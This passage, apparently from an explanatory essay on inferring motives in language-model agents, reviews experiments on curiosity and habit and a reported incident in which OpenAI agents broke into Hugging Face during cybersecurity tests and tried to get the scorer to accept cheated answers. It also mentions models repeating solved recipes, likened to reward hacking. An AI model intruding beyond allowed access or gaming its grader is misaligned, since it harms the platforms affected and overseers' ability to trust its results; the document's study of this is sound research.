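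Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because keys usually matter in the games it read about in training. This association would be closer to a habit than to a goal, although someone who saw only these runs might conclude that the agent wanted keys. The plant-tending agent similarly opens a hatch because opening things used to be rewarded.

The agent could see the whole grid from the start, so the key revealed nothing new and the experiment didn't test curiosity. Arghal and colleagues chose a fully visible grid partly because language-model agents, including leading ones, did badly when they could see only part of it. The agents often retraced their steps needlessly, which made it hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of interest in the goal. Tests with closed hatches would have the same problem.

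The researchers also trained a small network to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were sensible on the reconstructed one. Many apparent lapses may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid. This explanation is tentative, because the reconstruction was imperfect and changing the internal activity at single layers didn't reliably change what the agent did.

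### Choosing what to learn

In most experiments, researchers give a model a goal and observe how it pursues it. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals. In their game, players tried to brew six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients. On each of 144 turns, the player chose a potion, guessed its recipe and learned whether the guess was right. A surprise test on all the recipes followed. The researchers compared 50 runs of each of five models with the choices of 175 people.

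Once a player knows one recipe, it can succeed on every remaining turn by brewing the same potion. Trying another potion means giving up guaranteed success to learn something. Human participants got no extra money or course credit for learning recipes, yet they usually explored several potions, then practised the ones they had solved. They were right on 40% of turns during the game and 64% in the test.

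GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B were right more often than people during the game but did much worse in the test, because they kept repeating recipes they already knew. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where a system exploits an easy way to score. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more widely and scored almost perfectly on the recipes it had been able to practise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, also did worse than people during the game. Runs of the same model varied much less than people did.

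Asking models to reason step by step improved their scores during the game and partly reduced the drop in the test for GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act like human participants made little difference. The main conclusions still held when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words.

If a model keeps brewing a potion it has already solved, any drive to learn the game's rules must be weaker than its attraction to success. This is limited evidence of what it would do elsewhere, especially since GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment. It is also unclear whether Gemini explored out of curiosity. It may have taken the game as a request to learn every recipe, or expected a test. To find out, researchers could tell the model that it already knows one recipe, that its only task is to brew as many potions as possible, and that the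 recipes will never matter again. If it still gave up successes to try other recipes, its behavior would look much more like curiosity.

### Reading motives from a real incident

Motives are even harder to identify outside controlled experiments. During tests of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI invited the research nonprofit METR to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the tests were scoring them.

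An interest in scoring fits several explanations. Knowing how it is scored would help an agent that wants a high score, but an agent that wants to do the task properly might also want to know what counts as success. Training might have left the agents with a habit of investigating whatever scores them, or they might have been curious about an unfamiliar system. They may also have mainly wanted the answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

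Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to get the scoring system to accept answers they had reached by cheating. This makes it less likely that they only wanted to do the task properly, but they could also have acted out of habit or curiosity.

Controlled tests with the same models could separate these explanations. An agent that wants a high score should lose interest in the scoring once its score is final and nothing else depends on it. A curious agent should be just as interested in an equally unfamiliar system unrelated to its score. If the agents kept investigating the scoring after they had nothing left to learn about it, habit would be a more likely explanation. Researchers could also check training records to see whether learning about the scoring had often led to reward. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to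 be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would make such tests possible.

The agents' writing during the incident is also evidence, but it may be incomplete or misleading. According to Mother Jones, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to search the records. They noticed no lies from it, but weren't confident that they would have detected one.

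### Tests still to run

Researchers have tried versions of some of the probes for the plant-tending agent on language-model agents, though usually for other purposes.

| Probe | Closest experiment | Why it leaves the question open |
|---|---|---|
| Useless information | Zhang and colleagues' search tool that returned irrelevant text | The tool sometimes recovered, so another search could still have helped |
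| Repetition | Molinaro and colleagues' game with potions the model had already solved | Repeating a potion brought success as well as a familiar result |
| Control for habit | Arghal and colleagues' useless key | The agent could already see everything |
| Stakes | Zhang and colleagues' price for each search | The price of looking changed, but the importance of the answer did not |

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language-model agent will keep giving something up to watch noise, or whether it prefers to learn one of two equally uncertain facts because only that one affects its goal. Published experiments also don't appear to have let such an agent choose between improving something it will never see and improving only how that thing looks. Such studies may exist under other names, since researchers use "curiosity" and "exploration" for many different things.

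Some of these probes would take little effort to run. An experimenter could give an agent a task, a limited number of commands and a sealed file, and explain that the file can't affect the task. Opening the file would use up some of the commands. To check whether the agent opens files out of habit, the experimenter could include a second file that takes the same number of commands to open but contains text the agent has already read.

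Amayuelas and colleagues point out that a language model brings vast knowledge to every task, so an experimenter can easily confuse what the model already knew with what it has just learned. An agent trained only on plants does not present this difficulty. With a language model, the experimenter would have to invent the file's contents to know what is new to it.
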